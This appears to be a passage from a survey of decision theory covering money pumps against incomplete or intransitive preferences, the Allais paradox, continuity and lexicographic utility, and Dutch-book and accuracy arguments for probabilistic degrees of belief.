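A simpler way to avoid losses is to keep what you have unless you prefer the alternative. Under this rule the woman keeps the law firm at $90,000 if someone offers her the orchestra. If she already has the orchestra, she keeps it when the law firm offers $91,000. But if she has the law firm at $90,000 and it offers her $91,000, she accepts. An observer would record a cycle: $90,000 at the law firm over the orchestra, the orchestra over $91,000 at the law firm, and $91,000 over $90,000.

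Yet nobody can pump her through a series of swaps that leaves her worse off, because she swaps only for things she prefers and her strict preferences are transitive. Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) argues that choices can be intransitive in this way and still be rational. The argument does not help Mr. S., because his preferences and his choices are both cyclic.

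The rule also explains why people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The woman would leave the orchestra only for a raise of at least $40,000, but would accept a pay cut of at most $10,000 to leave the law firm for the orchestra. Behavioural economists usually say that a person's preferences change with what she has. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), Mandler objects that this makes it impossible to judge whether a decision makes her better or worse off. If her preferences are incomplete, they can stay the same whichever job she has.

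Such gaps create a problem for economists who advise governments. According to Mandler, people consistently report that a little more pollution would do them far more harm than a little less would do them good. A wide range of environmental standards can then pass a cost-benefit test, and the test gives no basis for choosing among them.

However, keeping what you have can mean missing a sure gain. Suppose the woman has the law firm job at $90,000, and the recruiter offers to swap it for the orchestra job and then swap the orchestra job for the law firm job at $91,000. She refuses the first swap because she does not prefer the orchestra job, so she never gets the extra $1,000.

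*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a rule that avoids both sure losses and missed gains. The agent looks ahead at all the available plans, sets aside any that are worse than another, and picks one of the rest. If it later has to break a tie, it avoids anything worse than an option that was available earlier. The woman would set aside the plan of staying at $90,000, because she could get $91,000. She would make the first swap and could then either stay with the orchestra or return to the law firm. Petersen proves that the rule works under certainty and, with a suitable form of backward induction, under uncertainty.

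These results do not even require transitivity. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) argues that rationality requires only **Suzumura consistency**, not completeness or transitivity. A person violates this condition if she ranks each option in a chain at least as high as the next, strictly prefers one of them to the next, and ranks the last at least as high as the first. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste violates it, but someone who prefers A to B and B to C and does not rank A against C satisfies it. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the same condition without assuming completeness, so both sides accept it.

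### Whether the gaps disappear

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in the LessWrong post *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them. An agent that refuses any swap that one of its utility functions ranks as a loss misses sure gains, as the woman did when she refused to leave the law firm. It can do better by committing in advance to accept some of these swaps, and those commitments fill in the gaps in its preferences. In a comment on the post, Thornley replied that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. Petersen's rule supports his reply, because an agent following it gets the sure gains without filling in the gaps.

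Wentworth raised a different objection in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent that follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favoured that plan. Its preferences may still be formally incomplete, but the gaps no longer affect what it does.

Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but this does not show that it prefers hay. Offered the same choice again, it might go to the water. Petersen's reply is right about the mule's preferences but does not fully answer Wentworth, who was asking about behaviour.

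Under Thornley's policy, gaps can have less and less effect. Suppose the woman turns down the law firm at $98,000 and joins the orchestra at $60,000. If the firm later offers $75,000, $85,000 or $95,000, she will refuse, although her preferences allow her to accept any of these offers. She now acts as if playing the cello were worth at least $38,000 a year to her, whereas if she had taken the law job, she would have acted as if playing were worth at most $38,000.

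Petersen proves two limits to this process. If no unexpected options appear, the agent's choice between the plans that were acceptable at the start remains open. If unexpected options do appear, at least one option from each class remains acceptable, provided that the options fall into classes where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. The woman's jobs do not fall into such classes, because she can compare the law firm at $105,000 with both the law firm at $90,000 and the orchestra, but cannot compare those two with each other. The second limit therefore applies only to agents whose preference gaps no improvement could close, and most human gaps are probably not like that.

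Wentworth's objection is therefore partly right about people like her. A long enough series of related offers can make her preferences look almost complete. But these apparent preferences depend on which job she happened to take first, so no utility function could have predicted her choices from the start.

### Choices that depend on the past

Under Thornley's policy, two women with the same preferences may choose differently from the same options. Both can have the law firm at $90,000 or the orchestra at $60,000, but one turned down the law firm at $91,000 yesterday. She must take the orchestra, while the other may take either. Gustafsson would say that the first woman is letting a sunk cost influence her, since the $91,000 offer is gone whatever she does.

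This criticism is much stronger when the past overrides a preference, as it does for a resolute Mr. S. The woman's preferences do not settle her choice, so she needs some other way to decide. She could toss a coin, which is as irrelevant to the merits of the two jobs as yesterday's offer, but the coin would not protect her from a loss as remembering the offer does.

*Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) includes the sunk cost effect among the supposed anomalies that incomplete preferences may explain. Suppose a man has a preference gap between going to a concert and staying at home, and a $50 difference either way would not settle it. He buys a $50 ticket that he can't return. If he then stays at home, he has paid $50 for an evening he could have had for free. He can avoid that result only by going to the concert, and going because he has paid does not go against any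 of his preferences. This policy does not require him to go if he falls ill and would now much rather stay at home, since he did not foresee the illness and his preferences have changed.

Taken literally, however, Thornley's policy makes the past matter too much. A woman who turned down $98,000 from a law firm at thirty would have to refuse $97,000 at fifty, even if the two offers were unrelated. She could instead limit the policy to offers she could foresee when she made the earlier choice. That would still protect her from the money pump, which counts against her preferences only if she knew the whole series of offers from the start.

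## Independence and continuity in choices under risk

Of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, completeness and transitivity apply to sure things as well as lotteries, while independence and continuity apply only to lotteries. The money pump against people who violate independence works about as well as the one against Mr. S., but nobody has found an equally good one against people who violate continuity.

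### The Allais choices

Independence requires that, for any lotteries X, Y and Z and any probability *p* between 0 and 1, an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers

*p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z.

The first of these mixtures gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. Fishburn presents the usual defence, which splits the mixture into two stages. Suppose a wheel decides whether a woman gets Z or the lottery she chose beforehand. Her choice matters only if the wheel does not give her Z, so she should choose X, which she prefers.

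In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published what is still the best-known objection. His prizes were in francs, but *Money-Pump Arguments* gives them in dollars. One of a hundred tickets decides the prize:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
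| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B because they do not want to risk getting nothing when they could be sure of a million. They also prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are nearly the same (10 and 11 per cent) and D's prize is five times as large.

These choices violate independence. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. The first eleven tickets offer the same choice in both pairs, between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Someone who prefers the certain million should therefore choose A and C, and someone who prefers the 10 in 11 chance should choose B and D. If someone is indifferent between the two, independence and the other three axioms together require her to be indifferent in both pairs.

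Expected utility leads to the same conclusion. Let the utility of $0 be 0, that of $5 million be 1, and that of $1 million be *v*. She prefers A to B only if

*v* > 0.89*v* + 0.10, and therefore 0.11*v* > 0.10.

But she prefers D to C only if 0.10 > 0.11*v*, so no value of *v* fits both choices.

Allais concluded that the axiom was unreasonable. According to Fishburn, the statistician Leonard Savage thought instead that many people would be alarmed by the inconsistency and want to change one of their choices. Both relied on what seems reasonable on reflection. The money-pump argument is supposed to provide a further reason to accept the axiom.

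### Trading before a draw and after it

The woman described earlier prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose she has a ticket that wins $1 million if a die shows 1, 2, 3 or 4.

Before the roll, a trader offers, for $100, to replace the prize with a coin toss for $3 million. That would give her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, so she accepts. If the die shows 4 or less, the trader offers her a certain $1 million in place of the coin toss for another $100, before the coin is tossed. She accepts again. She now has the prize on her original ticket but is $200 poorer. If the die shows 5 or 6, she wins nothing, as she would have with the original ticket, and is $100 poorer.

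*Money pumping*, a post on LessWrong, calls this a weak money pump. The trader cannot repeat it immediately because the die has been rolled, whereas he could lead Mr. S. around his cycle again and again.

Like the simple pump against Mr. S., this one fails if she looks ahead. She can see that she would trade back after the roll, so the first trade would cost her money for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore puts the payment first, as before. She starts with the one-in-three chance of $3 million, and the trader offers to leave her alone for $100. If she refuses and the die shows 4 or less, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss. She knows that she would accept, so refusing now gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers her present ticket minus $100, so she pays. Yet she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

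This pump requires her to prefer the certain million to the coin toss. The book gives another pump, adapted from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, that works on anyone with the Allais preferences. Suppose a coin toss will give her C on heads and B on tails. The trader offers to leave her alone for $100. If she refuses, he will wait for the toss and then charge $200 to replace C with D, or B with A. She would accept either swap.

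Before the toss, she has a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, a 5 per cent chance of $5 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. If she expects to make the later trade, her chances are the same, but she will be $200 poorer. She therefore pays $100 to avoid paying $200, although she could have refused both times and paid nothing.

Both pumps apply to people whose preferences reverse. The full axiom also rules out preferring X to Y while being indifferent between their mixtures with Z. Someone with these preferences would still prefer a slightly worse version of X to Y, but she would prefer Y's mixture with Z to the worse version's mixture with Z, so her preferences would reverse too. This step requires transitivity. She might instead have a preference gap between the original mixtures, neither preferring one nor being indifferent, and only completeness rules that out.

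### Risks already borne

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina replied that arguments like these wrongly ignore the risks a person has already run. He gave the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. When Abigail wins, Benjamin asks for another toss, arguing that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She can reasonably refuse because he already had his chance in the first toss.

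The woman waiting for her coin toss can say something similar. She has already run a one-in-three risk of winning nothing. If she counts that risk, keeping the toss gives her an overall one-in-three chance of $3 million, while taking the million gives her an overall two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers the chance of $3 million, so she keeps the toss. No trader can then exploit her, because she judges every later choice as part of the lottery she began with.

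*Money-Pump Arguments* assumes instead that only what the agent can still get should matter. The book's description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. The mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets it because her mother chose her" are different outcomes. When outcomes are described this way, her preferences satisfy independence and she is not a counterexample.

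It is less clear what the gambler cares about. Suppose two friends each hold a ticket for a coin toss for $3 million, one because she rolled a 4 and the other because someone gave it to her. Machina's view allows the first to keep her ticket and the second to swap hers for $1 million, even though both now face the same possible results. The first would also have to decide how far back to count the risks she has run.

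This is a real drawback, but Machina's gambler does better than a resolute Mr. S. She never turns down what she prefers at the time, because her preference after the roll already reflects the earlier risk. The money pump gives her a reason to change only if she accepts that past risks should not matter.

### Caring about the spread of outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak defended the Allais choices in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She thinks a rational person may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread, for instance by giving the worst ones more weight than their probabilities.

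In her theory, one lists the outcomes from worst to best as *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, … *x*<sub>n</sub>. The value of a gamble is

*u*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *r*(*p*<sub>2</sub>)[*u*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) − *u*(*x*<sub>1</sub>)] + … + *r*(*p*<sub>n</sub>)[*u*(*x*<sub>n</sub>) − *u*(*x*<sub>n−1</sub>)],

where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the chance of getting *x*<sub>k</sub> or something better. The function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the chance of improving on the worst outcome counts for less.

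Suppose that *r*(*p*) = *p*² and that the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth

0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. She therefore chooses A and D, as many people do.

The coin-toss pump also works on a person who cares about the spread of outcomes. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, Buchak accepts that a person should prefer one gamble to another if it gives better results with the same probabilities. This principle is the only assumption about risk needed to show that losing $100 is better than losing $200 when the chances of each prize are the same. The pump therefore does not simply assume that caring about spread is irrational.

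To avoid paying, she must refuse the later trade even though she would then prefer to make it. The book cites Buchak for this form of resolute choice and rejects it for the same reason as in the case of Mr. S. So for people who decide one step at a time, the argument for independence is about as good as the argument against cycles, and it has the same weakness.

### The postulate Georgescu-Roegen blamed

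Unlike Samuelson, Georgescu-Roegen thought independence was too obvious to be the problem with the cardinal theory. In *Utility*, he blamed the postulate that every gamble is exactly as good as some sure bundle. He objected that this extension of the indifference postulate denies that risk adds "an essentially different dimension" to what a person chooses.

He also used the indifference postulate against economists who accepted ordinal but not cardinal utility. He argued that if they treat it as a logical necessity for goods, they must accept it for gambles too. They then have the matches between gambles and sure things that a cardinal scale requires.

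His postulate differs slightly from continuity, which makes every gamble exactly as good as some sure thing only if there are enough sure things to choose from. Suppose a woman values money in proportion to its amount but can receive only whole dollars. She satisfies all four axioms, but no sure sum is exactly as good to her as an even chance of $1.

He was right that independence alone does not produce a single scale of utility, since a person who satisfies independence but not continuity may need several. But his diagnosis does not explain the Allais choices, because they violate independence whether or not continuity holds.

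His doubts about measuring risk went further. Fontini (2005), in *Probability and Uncertainty*, adapts an example of his with four urns. A woman will win if she draws a white ball, and she knows the following:

- **First urn:** half the balls are white and half are black.
- **Second urn:** half of 3,426 draws were white.
- **Third urn:** one of two draws was white.
- **Fourth urn:** it contains some balls.

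She might put the chance of white at one half for each urn, yet prefer the urns in that order because she has better evidence about the first than about the last. Georgescu-Roegen concluded that a single number cannot represent an expectation. Fontini interprets this as a lexicographic ranking based on a probability and its credibility. If probability came first, however, someone who cares about evidence would have to prefer a poorly supported 51 per cent chance to a 50 per cent chance known for certain, which is hard to believe.

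### A penny, a dollar and death

Fishburn tests continuity with an example in which a woman chooses between $1 and a gamble on a new penny. Someone flips the penny *n* times and executes her if it lands heads every time; otherwise, she gets $2. If she prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to death, continuity requires her to take the gamble for some value of *n*. With 100 flips, she would die in only one of more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences.

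Suppose she would refuse the gamble no matter how many flips it involved, and would even rather have a penny for certain. The gamble is then worse for her than any sum of money but better than certain death. Nothing on the list from death to a penny to a dollar is exactly as good as the gamble, so Georgescu-Roegen's postulate fails too.

The gamble could pay even less, such as one penny more than the sure dollar. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 risk of death trades money against risk at $10 million per death. At that rate, a penny makes up for a risk of one in a billion, which is slightly more than the chance of thirty heads in a row. She should therefore accept the gamble with thirty flips.

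According to Fishburn, defenders of continuity often point out that people cross streets and drive cars. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a parent who drives to work may be earning the money that keeps a family alive, and staying at home has its own dangers. People may also treat very small risks as if they were zero.

A driver who goes ten miles out of her way to save $2 is better evidence for continuity. American roads have a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven, so she accepts a roughly one in ten million risk of death to save the money. If she knows this and still goes, she does not put survival strictly before money. Many people make such trips, so continuity probably describes most people reasonably well.

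A single acceptance like this shows that she will trade some risk of death for money, but no number of refusals could show that she never will, because she might still accept a smaller risk. Even if everyone accepted, a person who always refused would not necessarily be irrational.

### Almost a money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* tries to show that such a person is irrational. Suppose the man who will not accept any risk of death for a second candy bar has two bars and a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of sudden death. He would give up half a bar to remove that chance, because he would still have more than one bar and no risk. He would give up the same half bar if the chance were one in 10<sup>60</sup> or smaller.

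A seller can therefore collect a fixed fee for a change that almost certainly makes no difference. The book calls this "almost a money-pump argument" because the man with the candy gets certain survival in exchange for his half bar, and he could not have got that by refusing the offer. Mr. S., by contrast, pays $20 for a job he could have kept for free.

A similar argument can be made against someone who will pay for any chance, however small, of a much better outcome. The hospital planner who puts lives before costs would spend any sum to raise the expected number of lives saved by one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The book calls such behaviour fanatical, but admits that it may be justified if one outcome is infinitely better than another. That is a large concession, because people who violate continuity often think one outcome is infinitely better.

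Money-pump arguments cannot establish continuity, because a rule can violate it without exposing those who follow it to a sure loss. The book describes one such rule, Stochastic Leximin, which satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* similarly derives independence from consistent behaviour in sequences of choices, but adds continuity as a separate assumption.

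### Several ranked utilities

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom from expected utility theory and kept the others, including the version of independence for options that a person finds equally good. The result is a ranked series of utility functions instead of a single one. In *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, Blume et al. describe the resulting rule, in which each gamble gets a list of expected utilities and the person compares the lists lexicographically, turning to a later entry only when all earlier ones are equal.

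With two utility functions, she prefers X to Y exactly when

*E*<sub>1</sub>(X) > *E*<sub>1</sub>(Y), or *E*<sub>1</sub>(X) = *E*<sub>1</sub>(Y) and *E*<sub>2</sub>(X) > *E*<sub>2</sub>(Y),

where *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> are the expected values of the first and second utilities. For the man with the candy, the first utility can be 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies, and the second can be the number of bars. Any risk of death lowers the first expected utility, so he considers the bars only when the risks are exactly equal.

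Some preferences need more than two levels, and Fishburn notes that the number may be infinite. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* explains the levels by sorting the steps between outcomes into classes. For the man, the step from death to one bar belongs to a higher class than the step from one bar to two, because even a tiny chance of the first matters more to him than the second for certain.

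The lower levels may have little effect in practice. Nearly everything the man does slightly changes his chance of dying, so he would almost never choose by the number of bars. To an observer, he would look like an ordinary expected utility maximiser who cared only about survival. Most people do not live like that, which is a better reason than any money-pump argument to doubt that they have such preferences.

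The same holds for goods without risk. Because the margarine eater's preferences are complete and transitive, no series of trades can lead her to pay for a bundle she could have kept for free. A trader may take a great deal of butter from her in exchange for one calorie, but she ends up with a bundle she prefers. Someone who finds her priorities absurd, or the planner's fanatical, is objecting to what they want. Exploitation arguments therefore give much less support to substitutability than to acyclicity.

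## Dutch-book arguments for consistent degrees of belief

The examples so far used dice, coins and numbered tickets, which have known probabilities. People have to rely on their own degrees of belief when they face risks such as rain tomorrow or a change of government, whose probabilities nobody knows. Expected utility theory treats these degrees of belief as probabilities. Dutch-book arguments are meant to show that they ought to follow the rules of probability, because someone whose degrees of belief break those rules will be willing to take a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

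### Belief as a betting price

Ramsey and, in the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti measured a person's beliefs by the bets she would accept. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If she would buy it for anything up to 60 cents and sell it for anything above that, her degree of belief in rain is 60 per cent.

Suppose she is also 60 per cent confident that it will not rain. She will then pay 60 cents for a ticket on no rain. The two tickets cost her $1.20 and exactly one of them pays $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she were only 40 per cent confident of each, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. She avoids a sure loss only if her two prices add up to $1.

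The mathematician Sherman Lehman wrote in 1955 that bookmakers call such a losing set of bets a "dutch book". Hájek reports in *Dutch Book Arguments* that there is little agreement on where the name came from.

### The theorem and its converse

Degrees of belief count as probabilities if they satisfy three rules:

- **Non-negativity:** no degree of belief is below 0.
- **Normalization:** a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a degree of belief of 1.
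- **Additivity:** if two claims cannot both be true, the degree of belief that one or the other is true is the sum of the degrees of belief in each.

The Dutch-book theorem is that if a person's prices break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. Someone who prices a ticket at minus 5 cents will pay a bookmaker 5 cents to take it, and may also owe him $1. Someone who prices a ticket on a tautology at 90 cents will sell it at that price and is certain to pay out $1.

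For additivity, suppose a single card is about to be drawn, and a man prices a ticket on red at 30 cents, one on blue at 20 cents, and one on "red or blue" at 60 cents. The bookmaker sells him the third ticket and buys the other two from him, which leaves him down 10 cents before the draw. He can't win the money back, because whatever he wins on the third ticket he owes on one of the other two.

Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: if a person's prices satisfy all three rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. Each bet has an expected value of zero under her own probabilities, so any finite set of them does too. A set that lost in every case would have a negative expected value.

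Without the converse, the theorem would give no one a reason to follow the rules, because people who followed them might face sure losses too. Similarly, as Hájek points out, everyone who breaks the rules will eventually die, but that is no reason to follow them, because everyone who follows them will die too.

### Learning from a forecast

Lehman and Kemeny's result covers only bets placed at a single time. A person can satisfy all three rules today and tomorrow and still lose money because of how she revises her beliefs in between.

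The usual rule for learning is **conditionalization**. When a person learns E and nothing more, her new degree of belief in A should be

*P*<sub>new</sub>(A) = *P*<sub>old</sub>(A | E) = *P*<sub>old</sub>(A and E) / *P*<sub>old</sub>(E).

David Lewis devised a Dutch-book argument for this rule, and Paul Teller first reported the argument in print in 1973. Suppose a woman knows that tonight's forecast will be either wet or dry and thinks each equally likely. She is 40 per cent confident that the forecast will be wet and rain will follow. Her degree of belief in rain given a wet forecast is therefore 0.4/0.5, or 80 per cent. But if the forecast is wet, she plans to be only 60 per cent confident of rain.

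Before the forecast, a bookmaker sells her three tickets at her own prices. If the forecast is wet, the first becomes an ordinary ticket on rain, and he buys it back at her new price.

| Ticket | She pays | She gets if the forecast is wet | She gets if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if the forecast is wet and it rains | $0.40 | $0.60, by selling it back | $0 |
| $0.80 if the forecast is dry | $0.40 | $0 | $0.80 |
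| $0.20 if the forecast is wet | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0 |
| Total | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

She loses 10 cents either way. If she planned to be more than 80 per cent confident, the bookmaker would reverse the bets. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed the converse, that conditionalization protects her from losing in this way.

To use a betting strategy that guarantees the agent a loss, the bookmaker must know in advance how she plans to update her beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Bas van Fraassen pointed out that no such strategy exists against someone who has made no plan. So the argument is at most a reason not to plan to depart from conditionalization.

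It also fails when the things a person might learn overlap, as Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019. In a game show, for example, a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and a contestant picks door 2. The host, who knows where the prize is, will then tell her either that it is not behind door 1 or that it is not behind door 3. Both statements are true if it is behind door 2. If she conditionalizes on whichever one she hears, her degree of belief in door 2 rises from a third to a half in either case. A bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket on door 2 from her for 33 cents before the host speaks and sell it back to her for 50 afterwards.

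She can avoid the loss by conditionalizing on which statement the host chose to make, because he makes only one. If he chooses at random when both are true, her degree of belief in door 2 stays at a third. Lewis's argument thus supports conditionalization only for someone who can list in advance the mutually exclusive things she might learn.

Some losses from bets made at different times do not reveal any mistake. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a man who has just taken a drug that will convince him, in an hour, that he can fly. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from him now for almost nothing that pays $1 if he can fly, then sell it back to him later for almost $1. But the man would be foolish to avoid this loss by starting to believe that he can fly.

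Christensen compared a person at two different times to a married couple. If a husband is 30 per cent confident of rain and his wife 40 per cent, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from him for 30 cents and sell one to her for 40. The couple loses 10 cents, but neither spouse has to be irrational. The comparison is less convincing for the woman with the forecast, since she already holds both her conditional degree of belief and her conflicting plan.

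### Sure gains

Even for beliefs held at a single time, it is not obvious why the possibility of a loss should matter. The woman who is 60 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of no rain would also sell both tickets for a total of $1.20. She would have to pay out $1 on only one, so she would make a sure profit of 20 cents. Hájek calls this a Czech book. The chance of a sure gain seems to be as good a reason for her to keep her beliefs as the risk of a sure loss is to change them.

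He solves this by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Someone who is 50 per cent confident of each outcome will then buy both tickets at 40 cents each, and she also gains 20 cents whatever happens. A bookmaker can therefore offer anyone a sure gain, but only people who break the rules will accept a sure loss, which restores the asymmetry the argument needs.

### Two bets together

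Frederic Schick raised a harder problem in 1986. The argument assumes what philosophers call the package principle, that the value of two bets together is the sum of their separate values. Someone who has already bought the rain ticket for 60 cents can see that adding the other ticket would guarantee her exactly $1, so she may refuse to pay more than 40 cents for it, although she would have paid 60 cents for it on its own. At 40 cents she breaks even without changing her beliefs.

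Skyrms, in *Coherence*, replies that if prices are consistent, the price of two bets together must equal the sum of their separate prices. If a bookmaker sells one bet for an ounce of gold and another for two ounces, he has in effect sold the pair for three. He did receive three ounces, but it does not follow that he should be willing to sell both bets at those prices. A man with two coats might sell either for $20 and still refuse $40 for the pair, because he would have no coat left to wear.

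Hájek gives an example in which one bet changes the prospects of another. A man is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics. Once he has bet on Labour, a bet on her good mood is worth less to him. Defenders could set such cases aside, but then the argument would no longer show that every violation of the rules is irrational.

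The package principle is least plausible for infinitely many bets. Suppose a lottery draws one whole number, with no upper limit, and a man thinks every number is equally likely. His degree of belief in each number has to be zero, because any positive amount would add up to more than 1 over enough numbers. He would therefore be willing to give away, for each number, a ticket that pays $1 if that number is drawn. If he gave them all away, he would owe $1 whichever number came up.

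Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne deny that this makes him irrational. They describe Eve choosing among infinitely many slices of an apple. She wants as many as possible, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Each slice is worth taking whatever else she takes, but taking them all would be a disaster. Likewise, the man can find each bet acceptable and still refuse the whole set.

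Schick's reply is less attractive in the rain example, which needs only two bets. The woman refuses to pay $1.20 for the pair because she knows that exactly one ticket will pay. If she uses that knowledge to price the pair, it is hard to see why she should ignore it when she forms her beliefs. But this objection is to her beliefs themselves, and the bets add little to it.

### What the price assumes about money

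Schick's objection also applies to how the argument measures belief. A price of 60 cents for a $1 ticket represents a 60 per cent degree of belief only if each additional cent is worth as much to the buyer as the one before.

Hájek gives the example of a person who needs $1 for the bus home. If she has exactly $1, she may refuse to pay even a cent for the rain ticket, though she is 60 per cent confident of rain. If she has only 50 cents, which will not get her home, she may spend all of it on a ticket that she thinks has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Her prices would suggest degrees of belief of 0 and 50 per cent, when they are actually 60 and 10 per cent.

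The Dutch-book argument therefore assumes that a dollar more if it rains exactly makes up for a dollar less in some equally likely case, however much the person already has. This is substitutability applied to money in different events, with a fixed rate of exchange added. The argument also assumes that each gamble has a price, a sure sum exactly as good as the gamble, but Georgescu-Roegen denied that such a sum must always exist. Someone who puts getting home before everything else does not trade in this way, even though her beliefs about the weather could be ordinary.

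A person who values every dollar equally can still have prices that misrepresent her degrees of belief if she cares about how a gamble's outcomes are spread. Suppose she follows the rule from the Allais example that squares each chance, and she is 50 per cent confident of heads. She will pay 25 cents for a $1 ticket on heads and 25 cents for one on tails, but $1 for the two together, so her prices don't add up even though her degrees of belief do.

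She might not have a single price for each ticket. If she will buy either rain ticket for up to 45 cents but sell it only for 60 cents or more, her buying prices add up to 90 cents and her selling prices to $1.20. She gains 10 cents if she buys both and 20 cents if she sells both, so nobody can inflict a sure loss on her. The statistician Cedric Smith showed in 1961 that such pairs of prices can violate the rules of probability and still avoid sure loss. Dutch-book arguments therefore do not show that people ought to have exact degrees of belief, just as money pumps do not show convincingly that people ought to have complete preferences.

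Some defenders settle the bets in utility instead of money. But the usual way of defining a person's utilities, which also goes back to Ramsey, starts from preferences that are transitive and meet several other conditions. As Hájek notes, the theorem that gives her a utility function from these preferences also gives her probabilities, so the Dutch-book argument is redundant.

### Inconsistent evaluations

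Like Lewis, Skyrms thinks the lost money only dramatises an inconsistency in how the person evaluates her options. Armendt (1993) defends a similar view in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* and calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency". The two rain tickets together guarantee $1, but the woman values them at a total of $1.20 when she considers them separately.

This reading no longer requires a bookmaker, but it still requires the package principle, because she contradicts herself only if valuing each ticket at 60 cents commits her to valuing the pair at $1.20. It also doesn't fit some violations well. In 1990, before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician might have been 90 per cent confident of it. She would have been willing to take 90 cents for a ticket that was certain to pay $1. But she gave the theorem only one value, so she did not contradict herself,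 and 90 per cent may have been what her evidence supported.

In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) tried to remove preferences from the argument. A person who is more confident of rain than of "rain or snow" seems to have made a mistake about the weather, whatever she wants and whether or not she bets. He therefore proposed that degrees of belief justify some bets as fair without requiring anyone to accept them, and that the beliefs are defective if they justify a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose.

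To deal with the package principle, he later confined the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally, and then extended the conclusion to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the defect may lie in combining inconsistent degrees of belief with such simple preferences. That objection seems right, and his example about rain and snow is more persuasive than his argument from bets.

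### Accuracy

The philosopher James Joyce proposed a defence in 1998 that does not mention bets. He starts from the idea that degrees of belief should be close to the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square each distance and add up the results. If it rains, the woman who is 60 per cent confident of both rain and no rain scores

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

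She scores the same if it stays dry. Someone who is 50 per cent confident of each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and so is closer to the truth, whether or not it rains. De Finetti had already proved the general result for squared distances. For any degrees of belief that break the rules of probability, there are others that satisfy the rules and are more accurate in every possible case, and no degrees of belief that satisfy the rules can be beaten in this way. Joyce extended the argument to a wider class of measures.

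The choice of measure matters. If we add up the distances without squaring them, both people score 1. With three equally matched horses, someone who gives each a one-third chance of winning scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while someone who gives each no chance scores only 1. Plain distance therefore gives the better score to the person who believes that no horse will win, even though one of them must.

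A good reason to prefer squared error is that a person who is 60 per cent confident of rain and 40 per cent confident of no rain expects her present beliefs to have the lowest squared error. If error were measured by plain distance, she would expect to do better by becoming certain of rain. But this reason appeals to expected accuracy, which already uses her degrees of belief as probabilities.

Joyce's argument involves a trade-off, even though it does not use money. If it rains, the woman's 60 per cent is closer to the truth about rain than the other person's 50 per cent. She is less accurate overall only because her larger error about "no rain" outweighs that advantage. Someone who refused to add errors about different claims could not say that either person was more accurate overall.

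### Belief and preference

Accuracy arguments and Dutch-book arguments both leave people free to want anything. The woman who is 60 per cent confident of both rain and no rain may have complete and transitive preferences among all possible outcomes. Correcting her confidence to 60 and 40 per cent would not settle whether she should prefer a wet day to a dry one, or whether any amount of wine should make up for a lost loaf.

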